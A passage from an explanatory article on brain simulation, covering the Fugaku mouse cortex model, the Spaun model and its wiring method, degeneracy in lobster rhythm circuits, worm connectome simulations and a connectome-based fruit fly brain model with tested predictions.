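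The announcement called the model a "virtual copy" of a mouse cortex and said scientists could use it to study Alzheimer's disease and epilepsy. Arkhipov was more careful, telling GeekWire that having such a model on a supercomputer "does not mean that such a model is complete or ...". He said the result showed that such simulations are technically feasible, but that making them realistic would take much more experimental data and model building. On its list of models, the institute calls the run a "proof-of-concept".

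Arkhipov named three things the model lacks: plasticity, the effects of neuromodulators such as dopamine, and detailed sensory input. The lack of plasticity is a serious obstacle to studying Alzheimer's, a disease of memory that develops over years. Speed is another obstacle, because the model runs 32 times slower than real time, so simulating one year would take Fugaku 32 years. A seizure lasts only seconds or minutes, so epilepsy is a more realistic target, provided the model's seizures match recorded ones.

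ScienceAlert reports that the team has used the model to study how brain waves synchronise and how the two hemispheres interact. A model of the whole cortex suits these studies, since a single patch has no second hemisphere. But a rhythm in the simulation could come from the rules used to fill in the wiring, and researchers would have to compare it with recordings from mice to find out.

The cortex is also only part of the mouse's brain, which has about 70 million neurons. Arkhipov expects that Fugaku could hold a similarly detailed model of a macaque monkey's brain, with 6 billion neurons, about 670 times as many as in the simulated mouse cortex. If the computing time grew in proportion, each second of the monkey's brain activity would take about six hours to simulate. The lack of measurements would be a bigger problem, since neuroscientists know far less about a macaque's cells and connections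 than about a mouse's.

In May 2026 the Allen Institute published an article on how close scientists are to emulating a brain. For the mouse, the article reported models of some brain regions and gave the 230,000-neuron model of visual cortex as its example. It did not mention the Fugaku run.

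## Spaun, a model built to perform tasks

In 2012 a group at the University of Waterloo in Canada published Spaun (Semantic Pointer Architecture Unified Network), a model much smaller than the large simulations described so far. Spaun receives pictures of digits through a simulated eye and writes its answers with a simulated arm, whereas none of the larger simulations had a body or produced an action. Chris Eliasmith, who led the group, regards behaviour as the brain's purpose. On this view, scientists should judge a brain model by what it can do and by whether it makes the mistakes people make.

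### The case against size without behaviour

In *Building a Behaving Brain*, Eliasmith compared Spaun with two better-known projects. IBM's project had by then reached 500 billion neurons, while the Human Brain Project was simulating far fewer in far more detail. He wrote that their models are hard to evaluate because they "do not remember, see, move, or learn". In a conference abstract, Eliasmith (2014) added that this also makes them hard to compare with what scientists know about the brain, since much of it is about behaviour.

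In *The use and abuse of large-scale brain models* (2014), Eliasmith and Trujillo expected large models to be useful only if modellers tie them closely to behaviour and use methods that let them vary the level of detail. They objected to insisting on one "correct" level of detail and expecting interesting behaviour to emerge from it, as the Blue Brain Project did.

The argument works well against the human-scale runs, which offered little that anyone could check, but it is too strong as a general rule. The Potjans-Diesmann circuit has no behaviour, but it has helped neuroscientists understand how the cortex's layers shape its activity. Good performance can also mislead, because a pocket calculator adds correctly without working anything like a brain. A model's errors and delays are therefore more informative than its correct answers.

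### One eye, one arm and eight tasks

*A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain* (Eliasmith, Stewart and colleagues, 2012) describes Spaun, a model of 2.5 million leaky integrate-and-fire neurons with about 8 billion connections. That is 3,200 connections per neuron, more than in either of the recent human-scale networks. The model includes about 20 of the roughly 1,000 areas that anatomists distinguish in the brain, including parts of the visual, frontal and motor cortex. Simulating one second of its activity took about two and a half hours.

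The eye is fixed and receives images of 28 by 28 pixels. The arm has mass, length and inertia, so the network has to control it as a physical object. An experimenter chooses a task by showing the letter A and a number, and the network performs all eight tasks in any order without anyone changing it in between.

| Task | Example of input | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | A handwritten 4 | A 4 in the same handwriting |
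| Recognition | A handwritten 3 | A 3 in Spaun's default writing |
| Gambling | Three options with different chances of reward | The option that currently pays best |
| List recall | 3 2 4 3 5 | 3 2 4 3 5 |
| Counting | Start at 3, count 2 | 5 |
| Question answering | 4 3 8 6; what is in position 4? | 6 |
| Finding a rule from examples | 342 gives 2, 345 gives 5, 347 gives 7; what does 340 give? | 0 |
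| Completing a pattern | 4 3 2, then 8 7 6, then 4 3 and a gap | 2 |

The university's announcement, *Waterloo researchers build giant brain* (2012), called Spaun "the world's largest simulation of a functioning brain". Spaun had less than a third as many neurons as IBM's first mouse-scale run, so the claim depends on the word "functioning". The researchers Rasmussen and Eliasmith (2013) were more modest, writing in *Modeling brain function* that current models fell short of modelling a whole brain.

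### Computing the connections

Blue Brain's modellers assembled cells and then observed what the network did, whereas Eliasmith's team first decided what each group of neurons should compute and then worked out the connections needed. Their method, the Neural Engineering Framework, treats the activity of a group of neurons as a code for a vector (a list of numbers). The supplement to *A large-scale model of the functioning brain* sets out the mathematics.

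The method starts with encoding, the rule by which a vector x makes neurons fire:

$$a_i(x) = G\left[\alpha_i\, e_i \cdot x + J_i\right]$$

Here a_i is the activity of neuron i. The vector e_i is the neuron's preferred direction, the kind of input that makes it fire most. The gain α_i sets how strongly the neuron responds, J_i is a constant background current, and G is the neuron model that turns current into spikes. The designers drew the preferred directions, gains and background currents at random, so each neuron responds differently to the same vector.

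Decoding recovers an estimate of x from the spikes by giving each neuron a fixed multiplier d_i and adding up the results:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_i a_i(x)\, d_i$$

A computer uses up to 5,000 sample values of x to find the multipliers that minimize the squared error. If the next group of neurons should receive some function of x, such as its square, the computer finds the multipliers that best reproduce that function instead.

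Nothing in the network has to store the estimate. The decoding step of one group and the encoding step of the next combine into a single weight for the synapse from neuron i to neuron j:

$$\omega_{ij} = \alpha_j\, d_i \cdot e_j$$

A made-up pair of neurons shows why this works. Suppose x is a number between −1 and 1. One neuron fires at 100x spikes a second when x is positive, the other fires at −100x when x is negative, and each is otherwise silent. Multiplying their firing rates by 0.01 and −0.01 and adding the results gives x. When x is −0.6, only the second neuron fires, at 60 spikes a second, and 60 × −0.01 is −0.6. If the second multiplier is 0.01 instead, the same spikes give 0.6, the absolute value of x. So the same neurons can pass on different functions of x through different outgoing weights. Real neurons have less simple response curves, and the method needs many of them to keep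 the error small.

In Spaun, this calculation replaced most learning. The group acknowledges in the supplement that brains could not find their weights this way, but the calculation takes several orders of magnitude less computing than training spiking neurons to do the same job. The group did train the visual system, using photographs of natural scenes and a standard collection of handwritten digits.

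### From the digits seen to the digits written

To test list recall, an experimenter might show Spaun the code for that task, "A3", and then the digits 4, 3, 2 and 6. The code makes the model's simulated basal ganglia, deep brain structures that help select actions, switch the network into a state for storing information. Each digit then appears for 150 ms, followed by a 150 ms blank.

The visual system compresses the 784 pixels of each image into a vector of 50 numbers that describes how the digit looks. Only the last stage of this system uses spiking neurons, because the full version would have needed about 250,000 more neurons than the computers could handle. Another group of neurons turns the visual vector into a vector for the concept, such as FOUR. This vector is the same whatever the handwriting.

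The network also has to remember the order. It combines each concept with a vector for its position, using an operation called circular convolution. For two vectors a and b with n numbers each, the result is

$$(a \otimes b)_k = \sum_{j=0}^{n-1} a_j\, b_{k-j}$$

where the subscripts wrap round at the end of the list. The result has the same length as a and b, so the network can add the pairs together in one memory:

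$$\text{memory} = P_1 \otimes FOUR + P_2 \otimes THREE + P_3 \otimes TWO + P_4 \otimes SIX$$

Neurons that feed back onto one another keep this sum active, although it fades with a time constant of about five seconds.

Spaun begins its answer when it sees a question mark. The basal ganglia reroute information, and the network reverses the convolution with P₁. This gives a vector close to FOUR, blurred by the other three pairs. The network matches this vector to a known motor command and expands that command into forces at the arm's joints, and the arm draws a 4. Spaun repeats this process for each position until the list ends. If the network can't identify an item, the arm draws a dash. For example, when shown 4 2 5 3 4 2, Spaun wrote 4 2 5 – 4 2.

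Longer lists put more pairs into the same memory, which makes each pair harder to extract. Spaun therefore forgets because of how it stores information, and its designers could compare its pattern of errors with people's.

### Recall and counting compared with people

People who repeat a list usually remember the first and last items best, and so did Spaun. Eliasmith and his colleagues made 40 copies of the model for each list length from four to seven digits, each with newly drawn neuron properties, and compared their recall with published averages for people. Of the 22 human averages, 17 fell within the model's 95 per cent confidence intervals. If the model's true averages were the same as people's, about one of the 22 would normally fall outside, or somewhat more because the human averages are uncertain too. Five did, which suggests a similar pattern of recall with some real differences.

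Eliasmith told Science News, in *Simulated brain mimics human quirks*, that such quirks are "the kind of thing we couldn't program in". That is only partly true of recall. Nobody entered the recall curve by hand, but the designers gave the memory two pathways that fade at different rates, which makes better recall of early and late items less surprising. They also set the decay using experiments on people. However, those experiments were not among Spaun's eight tasks, and the settings stayed the same for every task, so the designers did not simply fit the model to the result they reported. Eliasmith makes this good point in response to the worry about overfitting.

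In the counting task, Spaun receives a starting digit and a number of steps. The code for each number is the code for the previous one convolved with a vector called AddOne, so the network can count silently by repeating one operation. Spaun took 419 ± 10 ms per step, compared with 344 ± 135 ms for people counting silently. At that rate, Spaun takes about 1.7 seconds of biological time to count from 3 to 7, though its host computer could add 3 and 4 almost instantly.

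Eliasmith later wrote that Spaun takes the same time per count as people do. Spaun was 22 per cent slower than the human average, though still within the wide human range of 209 to 479 ms. The timing is more impressive because the designers did not fit it to the counting data. It depends largely on how long the effects of four neurotransmitters last, between 8 and 50 ms, which the designers took from measurements of real synapses. But Spaun's times varied far less than people's do.

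The times also became more variable as the count grew. The supplement presents this as Weber's law, a regularity in how people judge quantities. For time, the law usually means that the standard deviation is proportional to the duration, so a count four times as long would have four times the spread. But Hinton and colleagues (2004) explain that in human counting the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is proportional to the count, so a count four times as long has only twice the spread.

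Spaun's designers suggest in the supplement that small errors in its timing accumulate like a random walk. That would produce the rule for counting rather than Weber's law, so Spaun may resemble people more closely than they claimed. The published test used only five simulated individuals and counts of one to five, which is too little data to tell the two rules apart.

The comparison on pattern completion needs more caution. Spaun's raw score was 75 per cent over 40 runs, which its designers adjusted to 88 per cent to compare it with the 89 per cent that people get on similar items from Raven's Progressive Matrices, a standard intelligence test. People taking Raven's test choose among eight answers, while Spaun has to produce its own, so the designers assumed that in its failed runs it would have narrowed the choice to two and guessed right half the time. If they had assumed it guessed among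 all eight, the adjusted score would have been about 78 per cent.

Spaun recognised 94 per cent of handwritten digits it had not seen before, compared with about 98 per cent for people. The group compared Spaun's neurons with recordings from monkeys and rats and found similar changes in activity during memory and gambling tasks. Individual neurons matched less well, firing faster and more regularly than real ones. In the supplement, the group attributes this to the model having too few neurons.

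### Designed functions and invented wiring

The main objection to Spaun is that its designers decided what each part should do. A child learns what digits are and how to count, but they built the code for numbers, the positions in a list and the AddOne operation into the model. Spaun's synapses change only in the gambling task, where it learns which option brings the most reward. In the supplement, the designers reply that a plausible learning rule could have produced every component separately. However, the rule needs an error signal that determines how each synapse changes, and they call it "a significant challenge" to explain how a brain would generate and direct such signals for a structure as complex as Spaun.

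Spaun's areas are connected in the same large-scale pattern as their counterparts in the brain, but the connection weights come from the calculation described above, not from a connectome. So Spaun's success shows that spiking neurons could recall a list in this way. Finding out whether human brains do requires other evidence.

Predictions can supply some of that evidence. As a list grows, Spaun's activity for each remembered item becomes steadily less like its activity for that item alone. In a rival theory, which gives each item its own slot in memory, the similarity stays the same. The model's second prediction is that people who answer questions about a list will do worst on the middle items, and equally well whether the question is about an item's identity or its position. In his essay, Eliasmith described these predictions as still untested. Recordings that contradicted the first prediction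 would count against Spaun's theory of memory, even if the model performed its tasks well.

Spaun also cannot learn a new task, knows little beyond the digits 0 to 9, and cannot move its eye. Its designers can add a task with relatively few extra neurons if it uses existing parts. The pattern task required only 900 more, which identify the task and redirect information, whereas an extra memory network would take about 200,000. Eliasmith considers this reuse of the same areas for different purposes the model's main contribution. It explains how a brain might switch between skills it already has, but not how the brain acquires them.

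### Markram's objection and BioSpaun

Henry Markram told Science News that Spaun "is not a brain model." He argued that it ignored important properties of neurons and was therefore unlikely to reveal anything about how the brain works. Christian Machens, a computational neuroscientist in Lisbon, called Spaun a breakthrough because it captured what scientists knew about the brain. He excused its limited learning because nobody understands how people learn so generally.

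In *BioSpaun*, Eliasmith, Gosmann and Choo (2016) answered Markram by replacing some of Spaun's point neurons with a model of a cortical cell that has 20 compartments and nine kinds of ion channel, similar in complexity to the Blue Brain cells. Spaun still recognised 94 per cent of digits with the new neurons in its highest visual area. Its counting and list recall did not noticeably change when the new neurons were in a frontal area that keeps track of the current task.

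This suggests that Spaun's abilities don't depend on having simple neurons. It is weaker evidence that branches are unimportant, because the researchers made the detailed cells behave much like point neurons by strengthening synapses far from the cell body to make up for the signal lost on the way. In a small test circuit, the detailed cells still carried a signal with about twice the error. Most of the model also kept its original neurons.

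The ion channels did let the researchers run a new kind of experiment. They imitated tetrodotoxin, a poison that blocks sodium channels, by disabling a share of those channels. In the visual area, blocking half of them hardly affected digit recognition, but blocking 72 per cent reduced it to guessing. In the frontal area, blocking about 20 per cent made the network lose track of its task. It often stopped counting before reaching an answer, and in list recall it began to write but did no better than chance after two items.

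One change to a channel thus produced different failures in different tasks, which the researchers could not have found with Spaun's original neurons or a resting cortex model. They acknowledged that much work remained to check these effects in living animals. BioSpaun adds the ion channels Markram complained were missing, but only in parts of the model, and it does not address the objection to the wiring.

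### Later versions

*Spaun 2.0* (Choo, 2018), a doctoral thesis, enlarged the model to about 6.6 million neurons and 12 tasks. The new version was more accurate than the original at list recall and at the two tasks that require finding a rule. Its visual system can process colour images of 256 by 256 pixels, and its arm can adjust when an unfamiliar force pushes on it. This adjustment is a form of learning, but it improves an existing skill rather than adding a new one.

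Spaun 2.0 can also follow general instructions, which partly answers the objection that its repertoire is fixed. In *How to build a brain* (2023), a talk published on diyhpl.us, Eliasmith said it was "a little bit weird to count tasks" because each new set of instructions can define another one. The instructions can still only use operations that the designers built in. Eliasmith also said that the overall architecture had changed little since the original, though its parts were larger and more sophisticated.

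## The crab's rhythm circuit and the worm's nervous system

Spaun's designers had to calculate its connections because nobody has a wiring diagram of a human brain. Biologists have had wiring diagrams of two tiny nervous systems for decades. One is a cluster of about 27 neurons that moves the stomach of a crab or lobster. The other is the 302-neuron nervous system of the millimetre-long worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. Neuroscientists still find it hard to predict what these systems will do, and a lack of computing power isn't the reason, because an ordinary computer can simulate either one.

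### Twenty million versions of a lobster circuit

The stomach cluster, called the stomatogastric ganglion, produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three types of neuron fire bursts of spikes in turn. In lobsters the cycle takes about a second and a half. A group of pacemaker neurons bursts by itself and inhibits the other two types, LP and PY. When the pacemakers fall silent, the LP neuron rebounds from the inhibition and fires. The PY neurons follow after a longer delay, and then the pacemakers burst again.

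Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, asked how precisely an animal must set the properties of these cells and synapses to get the rhythm. Their model had one neuron of each type, joined by seven inhibitory synapses. Each neuron was a single compartment with eight Hodgkin-Huxley-type currents. The researchers chose five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, all of which behaved like real cells cut off from their neighbours. They gave each synapse five or six possible strengths, from zero to strong enough to hold the receiving cell's voltage almost fixed. Then they simulated every combination:

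$$\underbrace{5 \times 5 \times 6}_{\text{neurons}} \times \underbrace{5^4 \times 6^3}_{\text{synapses}} = 150 \times 135{,}000 = 20{,}250{,}000$$

| Requirement | Networks that met it | Share of all networks |
|---|---|---|
| Three bursts in the right order | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| The same, and within the range of real lobsters on 15 measurements | 452,516 | 2.2% |

The 15 measurements included the length of the cycle, the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. The researchers took the acceptable range for each from recordings of 99 lobsters.

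The successful networks had little else in common. Each of the 150 combinations of neurons could produce the rhythm with some set of synapses. Across the successful networks, six of the seven synapses took every strength tested, including zero. The seventh, from LP to PY, was stronger than 3 nanosiemens (a unit of conductance) in only 0.1 per cent of the successful networks. That synapse is also weak in living animals, which supports the model.

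A cycle in real lobsters could last anywhere from 0.95 to 2.07 seconds. Prinz and colleagues therefore also picked a fast, a medium and a slow network from the successful ones, and searched for others within 10 per cent of each on all 15 measurements. They found 534, 633 and 207 respectively. Even among these close matches, the strengths of most synapses still varied over the whole range tested.

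The strengths of the synapses did not determine the rhythm either. Prinz and colleagues show five networks with identical synapses but different neurons. One produced the correct rhythm, another fired its bursts in the wrong order, and in a third network, two of the three cells fell silent.

### Why matching activity does not identify the mechanism

These results are a clear case of degeneracy, and the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron is a simpler example. Suppose a cell has a time constant of 20 ms and a threshold 15 mV above rest. In one imaginary animal, the cell receives 30 mV of excitation and 10 mV of inhibition. In another, it receives 50 mV and 30 mV. The net drive is 20 mV in both, so both cells fire 36 times a second, and you can't tell them apart from a recording of their spikes.

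If a drug halves inhibition in both animals, the net drive rises to 25 mV in the first cell and 35 mV in the second, and they fire about 55 and 89 times a second. A modeller with only the original recordings could have fitted either cell's pair of numbers, or countless others, and would have discovered a wrong choice only when something disturbed the cell.

The same change in a circuit's activity can also have several causes. *From the connectome to brain function* (Bargmann and Marder, 2013) describes a simulated network of five neurons. One pair alternates quickly, another pair alternates slowly, and a hub neuron between them follows the slow pair. The hub switches to the fast rhythm when any one of three things is weakened: the electrical links between the cells, the chemical synapses onto the hub, or the inhibition within each pair. An experimenter who saw only the switch could not tell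 which of the three had changed.

Real lobsters may differ less than the model networks do, though Prinz and colleagues cite experiments in which the strength of a given ion current, measured in the same identified neuron, varied severalfold between animals. *Models Wagging the Dog*, by Nowotny and Rabinovich, challenges the conclusion that animals build their circuits in such varied ways, and questions whether a database of models can settle the matter. Their caution is justified, because the simulations show which combinations would work but not which ones occur in lobsters. Each model network also had to produce only one rhythm under one set of conditions. Prinz and colleagues acknowledge that requiring it to keep working under the influence of different chemicals might rule out many combinations. Anyone who builds a model from recordings would still have to choose among the combinations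 that remain.

### One wiring diagram, several outputs

Ordinary synapses act on the cell next to them, but neuromodulators such as dopamine and neuropeptides can drift further or travel in the blood. They start chemical reactions inside the cells they reach that change how ion channels and synapses behave. Electron microscope images don't show where neuromodulators act.

Every neuron and synapse in the stomatogastric ganglion responds to neuromodulators, according to Bargmann and Marder. Some synapses have no effect until a modulator strengthens them, and modulators can make a steadily firing neuron fire in bursts. The ganglion also produces the gastric mill rhythm from time to time, and some neurons switch between this rhythm and the pyloric rhythm. The ganglion has no fixed boundary between the pyloric and gastric circuits, though physiologists draw them separately for convenience.

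An experiment on two living neurons shows how much a circuit's behavior can change while its wiring stays the same. The experimenters took two ganglion cells that do not normally connect and linked them through a computer, which measured each cell's voltage and injected the current an inhibitory synapse would have produced. The cells began to fire alternately. When the experimenters changed the strength of the artificial synapses, or the size of one ion current in the cells, the length of the cycle changed greatly.

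Larger circuits also depend on modulators. Around dawn, cells in the vertebrate retina release dopamine, which switches the retina from night vision to day vision. A simulation with one fixed set of connection strengths can therefore represent only one of the states that a real circuit passes through, even if its wiring is perfect.

### What the worm's map leaves out

In 1986 John White and three colleagues published a map of the worm's nervous system, the first connectome of any animal. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the mapping took 15 years. The team's computer, with 64 kilobytes of memory, could not handle the task, so they traced neurons by hand with coloured pens across printed electron microscope images of thin slices. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. The map combined parts of several worms, including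 a larva and a male.

A worm backs away from a light touch on the head and speeds up after a touch on the tail. Guided by the map, biologists soon began killing individual neurons with a laser to see which losses abolished these responses. They and others have since linked more than 60 per cent of the worm's neuron types to some behaviour.

But the map was a poor guide to which connections matter. The PLM neurons, which sense a touch on the tail, make 31 synapses onto 11 classes of neuron. Only one class, PVC, is essential for the response, and PLM connects to it through just two gap junctions and two chemical synapses. For a touch on the head, two of 58 synapses form the key link. Bargmann and Marder wrote that early guesses about how information flows through the worm were "largely incorrect".

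One reason is that the map does not show whether a chemical synapse excites or inhibits the receiving cell, or how strongly. Later mappers estimated strength from the size of each synapse, which is only an indirect measure. Gap junctions are also hard to see, and Zanichelli and colleagues note that most maps capture them incompletely.

The map also lacks the properties of the cells. Most of the worm's neurons seem to signal by smoothly rising and falling voltages, and few are thought to fire spikes, so the spiking point neurons of the human-scale simulations would represent them poorly. Experimenters have directly measured only a few of the worm's ion channels.

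Much of the worm's signalling bypasses synapses. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, and biochemists have identified 461 matching pairs of neuropeptides and receptors. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* combines such biochemical data with the anatomy and gene activity of each cell to produce a draft map of which neurons could signal to which others through neuropeptides. The network is dense, with a large, heavily interconnected core. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no simulation of the worm includes neuropeptides.

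Even a complete wiring map would be ambiguous. A sensory neuron called ADL detects a pheromone, a chemical that worms release to influence other worms. Its chemical synapses make the worm avoid the pheromone, while its gap junctions promote gathering with other worms. The wiring supports both behaviours, and context determines which one the worm shows.

*Benchmarking the Connectomes of Caenorhabditis elegans within the Reservoir Computing Framework* (Nichele, 2026) tests worm connectomes as networks with fixed connections and a trained output layer. Networks of the same size with randomised wiring often did better on the test tasks. Worms don't have to perform these tasks, so the result doesn't show that the wiring is unimportant to the worm, but it does make it unlikely that the pattern of connections gives a network some general ability without the right cells.

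### OpenWorm and BAAIWorm

OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, set out to build a detailed simulation of the whole worm. *OpenWorm* (Sarma, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes its progress after seven years. One program calculated the electrical activity of neurons and muscles, and another calculated how a soft body would bend in fluid when those muscles contracted. The simulated worm could move, but the modellers set the activity of the neurons by hand, and signals went only from the nervous system to the body. The movement therefore tested the model of the muscles and body more than that of the nervous system.

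The project lacked measurements for most ion channels, so the volunteers used data from related channels in other animals and adjusted the numbers with a search program. Sarma and colleagues wrote that the level of detail was still "inadequate for biological research".

In 2024 a Chinese team led by Lei Ma published BAAIWorm, which reused OpenWorm's cell shapes and body and added the missing feedback. The simulated worm senses the food concentration around it, its neurons respond, 96 muscles bend its body, and the movement changes what it senses next. It crawls towards food in a zigzag, as real worms do.

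The National Biomedical Imaging Center's announcement of its own team's work, *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*, describes a simulation of the worm's entire 302-neuron nervous system. Zanichelli and colleagues count 136 neurons in the model, or 45 per cent of the total, and list the rest as work still to do. Bossard and colleagues likewise call it a model of a sensorimotor circuit. The modelled neurons are very detailed, with compartments less than 2 micrometres long and 14 types of ion channel.

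The team checked five of these neurons against electrical recordings from living cells and assigned properties to the others according to their function. The connectome determined which neurons connect. A program repeatedly adjusted the strengths and delays of the connections until the network's activity resembled recordings from worms. The program did not have to match what is known about which neurons release excitatory or inhibitory transmitters.

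The team compared the correlations between pairs of neurons in the model with those in the recordings and found a mean squared error of 0.076. The square root of that is about 0.28, a considerable error when correlations run from −1 to 1. Even a smaller error would have been limited evidence that the synapses were accurate, because the program had tuned them to reproduce activity, and the lobster simulations show that many different settings can do this. The crawling doesn't settle whether the synapses were accurate either, since researchers have even used a worm's connectome to drive a simulated fly's body.

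The team also found that removing the model's synapses, gap junctions or neuron branches disrupted its activity and impaired its forward movement. Such drastic damage would probably disable many wrong models too. A more informative test would be to remove the same single neurons that experimenters have killed in living worms and see whether the model fails in the same way.

### Measuring the missing parts

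Optimists about brain simulation reply that all these gaps are missing measurements that scientists can make. Zanichelli and colleagues largely agree, and they attribute the slow progress of the earlier worm projects to immature tools. Biologists first made worm neurons respond to light in 2005, which let them activate a chosen cell with a flash, and only later recorded from most of the neurons in a moving worm's head.

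*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi et al., 2023) gives the optimists their best support. Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time, and watched the others using a protein that glows when a cell is active. For 23,433 pairs of neurons, they measured whether a signal got through, how strong and fast it was, and whether it excited or inhibited the second cell. The connectome doesn't show how strong a connection is or whether it excites or inhibits. The signals often differed from what the anatomy predicted, partly because many of them travelled outside synapses.

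An earlier conference abstract from the project, *Structure, function and dynamics of the C. elegans nervous system*, reports that simulations based on the measured signals matched the worm's spontaneous activity better than simulations based on anatomy. The measurements improve the models, as the optimists predicted. They have also changed which neurons appear important. *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome* (2025) finds that only one pair of neurons, AVEL and AVER, is among the best connected in both the anatomical map and the map of measured signals.

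The atlas covers only about a quarter of the 90,902 ordered pairs formed by the worm's 302 neurons. Activating one neuron at a time also reveals little about what happens when several are active together, as they are in a behaving animal. In 2023 Haspel and colleagues proposed using systematic perturbation to determine how every neuron in the worm responds to its inputs. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the plan would take thousands of hours of experiments, and that by 2025 its backers had not published detailed numbers or a funding proposal.

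Recording more activity without perturbing anything would also require many worms. Simeon and colleagues trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the networks could predict activity about 20 time steps ahead, at 0.7 seconds per step. Extending this to 180 steps, or roughly two minutes, would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

Combining data from many animals creates a further problem. Two worms of the same age can differ in 40 to 50 per cent of their synaptic connections. If the connection strengths within each animal balance one another, a modeller who mixes strengths from different animals can end up with a combination that no animal has. In the example of the two cells above, combining the first animal's excitation with the second's inhibition gives 30 mV of each, and the model cell never fires. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want the wiring, activity and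 molecules measured in the same individuals, which experimenters have rarely managed.

Modulators add to the measurements needed, because a signal that gets through in one chemical state may not get through in another. In a study reported in Neuroscience News' *Neuromodulators Organize Sequential Brain Activity Patterns*, researchers tracked nearly every neuron in the worm's brain as the animal steered by smell. The worm detected an odour, chose an angle, reversed and turned, and a single modulator, tyramine, coordinated the sequence. Valverde-Albacete (2026), in *Every route counts, but some count more*, models the worm's working connections as a changing mixture of five layers: electrical links, synapses, neuropeptides, hormones, and monoamines, the group of modulators that includes dopamine and serotonin. In this analysis, a few feedback loops dominate each network, and some of them match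 circuits that biologists already knew. If that holds up, experimenters could start by measuring the neurons in those loops in several chemical states, instead of repeating the whole atlas in each one.

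## The fruit fly simulations of 2024 to 2026

The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* has more than 400 times as many neurons as the worm, and since 2024 biologists have had a map of nearly its whole brain. The FlyWire project made the map from electron microscope images of thin brain slices. Software traced the neurons through the images, and people then spent 33 person-years correcting the tracing, as Mineault recounts in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026). The map omits gap junctions, which the worm's map includes, and neither map records the effects of neuromodulators. But the fly map lets a modeller copy each connection from an animal, whereas the human-scale simulations had to draw connections at random.

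### A brain model with one adjustable number

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synapses from the FlyWire map. Every neuron was the same leaky integrate-and-fire cell, with a voltage v and an input g that fades within milliseconds:

$$\frac{dv_i}{dt} = \frac{g_i - (v_i - V_{rest})}{20\ \text{ms}}, \qquad \frac{dg_i}{dt} = -\frac{g_i}{5\ \text{ms}}$$

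Each cell rests at −52 mV and fires at −45 mV. When neuron j fires, the program waits 1.8 ms and then changes the input of each neuron i that it connects to by

$$w_{ji} = \pm\, n_{ji} \times 0.275\ \text{mV}$$

where n is the number of synapses from j to i on the map. The sign is positive if j is excitatory and negative if it is inhibitory. The researchers worked out the signs from another group's predictions of which neurotransmitter each cell releases.

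In the model's equations, the receiving cell's voltage peaks at 0.157 times w about 9 ms after a single spike. A spike that arrives through 100 synapses therefore raises the voltage by 4.3 mV, and a resting cell needs input through about 160 synapses to rise the 7 mV to its threshold. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (Wang, Theilman and colleagues, 2025) reports that most connections have fewer than 100 synapses. Most cells therefore fire only when several inputs arrive close together.

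Wang's team ran the model on 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips, which imitate networks of spiking neurons, and it ran orders of magnitude faster than on conventional hardware. Even one thread of an ordinary processor can simulate one second of activity in about five minutes, so computing power was not an obstacle.

Shiu and colleagues took every number except 0.275 mV from earlier measurements and models. They chose that value so that a motor neuron called MN9 would fire at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate when the fly's sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the fly's extendable mouthpart. With only one number to adjust, they could not have tuned the model to match many separate results.

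### Predictions about feeding and grooming

Shiu and colleagues activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons and recorded which others fired. When they activated the sugar neurons at 200 spikes a second, 455 neurons responded, including several that move the proboscis. When they activated the sugar neurons on one side only, one of these proboscis neurons, MN9, fired faster on the opposite side, which fits the way a fly curves its proboscis towards food.

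They then compared the model with experiments on living flies. In many of these experiments, they used optogenetics to switch chosen neurons on or off with light.

| Prediction | Correct |
|---|---|
| Ten cell types known to respond to sugar would respond | 10 of 10 |
| Activating any one of those ten would make MN9 fire | 8 of 10 |
| Silencing any of the five that flies need for feeding on sugar would cut MN9's firing by over a fifth | 3 of 5 |
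| In a screen of 106 cell types, activating 11 would extend the proboscis | 10 of 11 |
| Activating the other 95 would not | 91 of 95 |
| Silencing any of six cell types would weaken the response to water | 5 of 6 |
| Silencing any of five others would not | 4 of 5 |

Of the 106 cell types in the screen, 14 made flies extend the proboscis. The model identified 10 of these, with one false alarm. This is more informative than its overall accuracy of 95 per cent (101 of 106 correct), because predicting "no movement" every time would have scored 87 per cent.

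The model also led to a discovery about Ir94e neurons, a group of taste neurons named after one of their receptors, which earlier work had linked to attraction to weak salt. In the model, these neurons suppressed MN9. When the researchers activated them in living flies, fewer flies extended the proboscis to a weak sugar solution. The model also correctly predicted that bitter-sensing neurons would block the response to strong sugar but Ir94e neurons would not.

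A second set of tests covered the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect to a cell called aBN1, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. In the model, only the first group strongly excited aBN1, though the wiring diagram might lead one to expect both to. Recordings from living flies matched the model. The second group also excites three inhibitory neurons that connect to aBN1, which probably explains the difference.

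Features missing from the model probably explain several of its mistakes. Every simulated neuron is silent until it receives input, so inhibiting an inactive cell has no effect. The model therefore missed the role of Phantom, an inhibitory cell type that seems to work by releasing other cells from inhibition. It also missed Usnea, a cell type flies need for feeding. When the researchers disabled a gene for processing neuropeptides in Usnea, flies fed as poorly as when Usnea was silenced, which suggests the cell works through a chemical signal the map doesn't record.

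Changing the 0.275 mV value by 30 per cent in either direction had little effect on accuracy. The model was more sensitive to how it treated glutamate, a transmitter that can excite or inhibit neurons in flies. The researchers assumed that glutamate inhibits. When they assumed instead that it excites, bitter and Ir94e neurons no longer suppressed MN9, and the false-alarm rate in the screen rose from 1 to 16 per cent.

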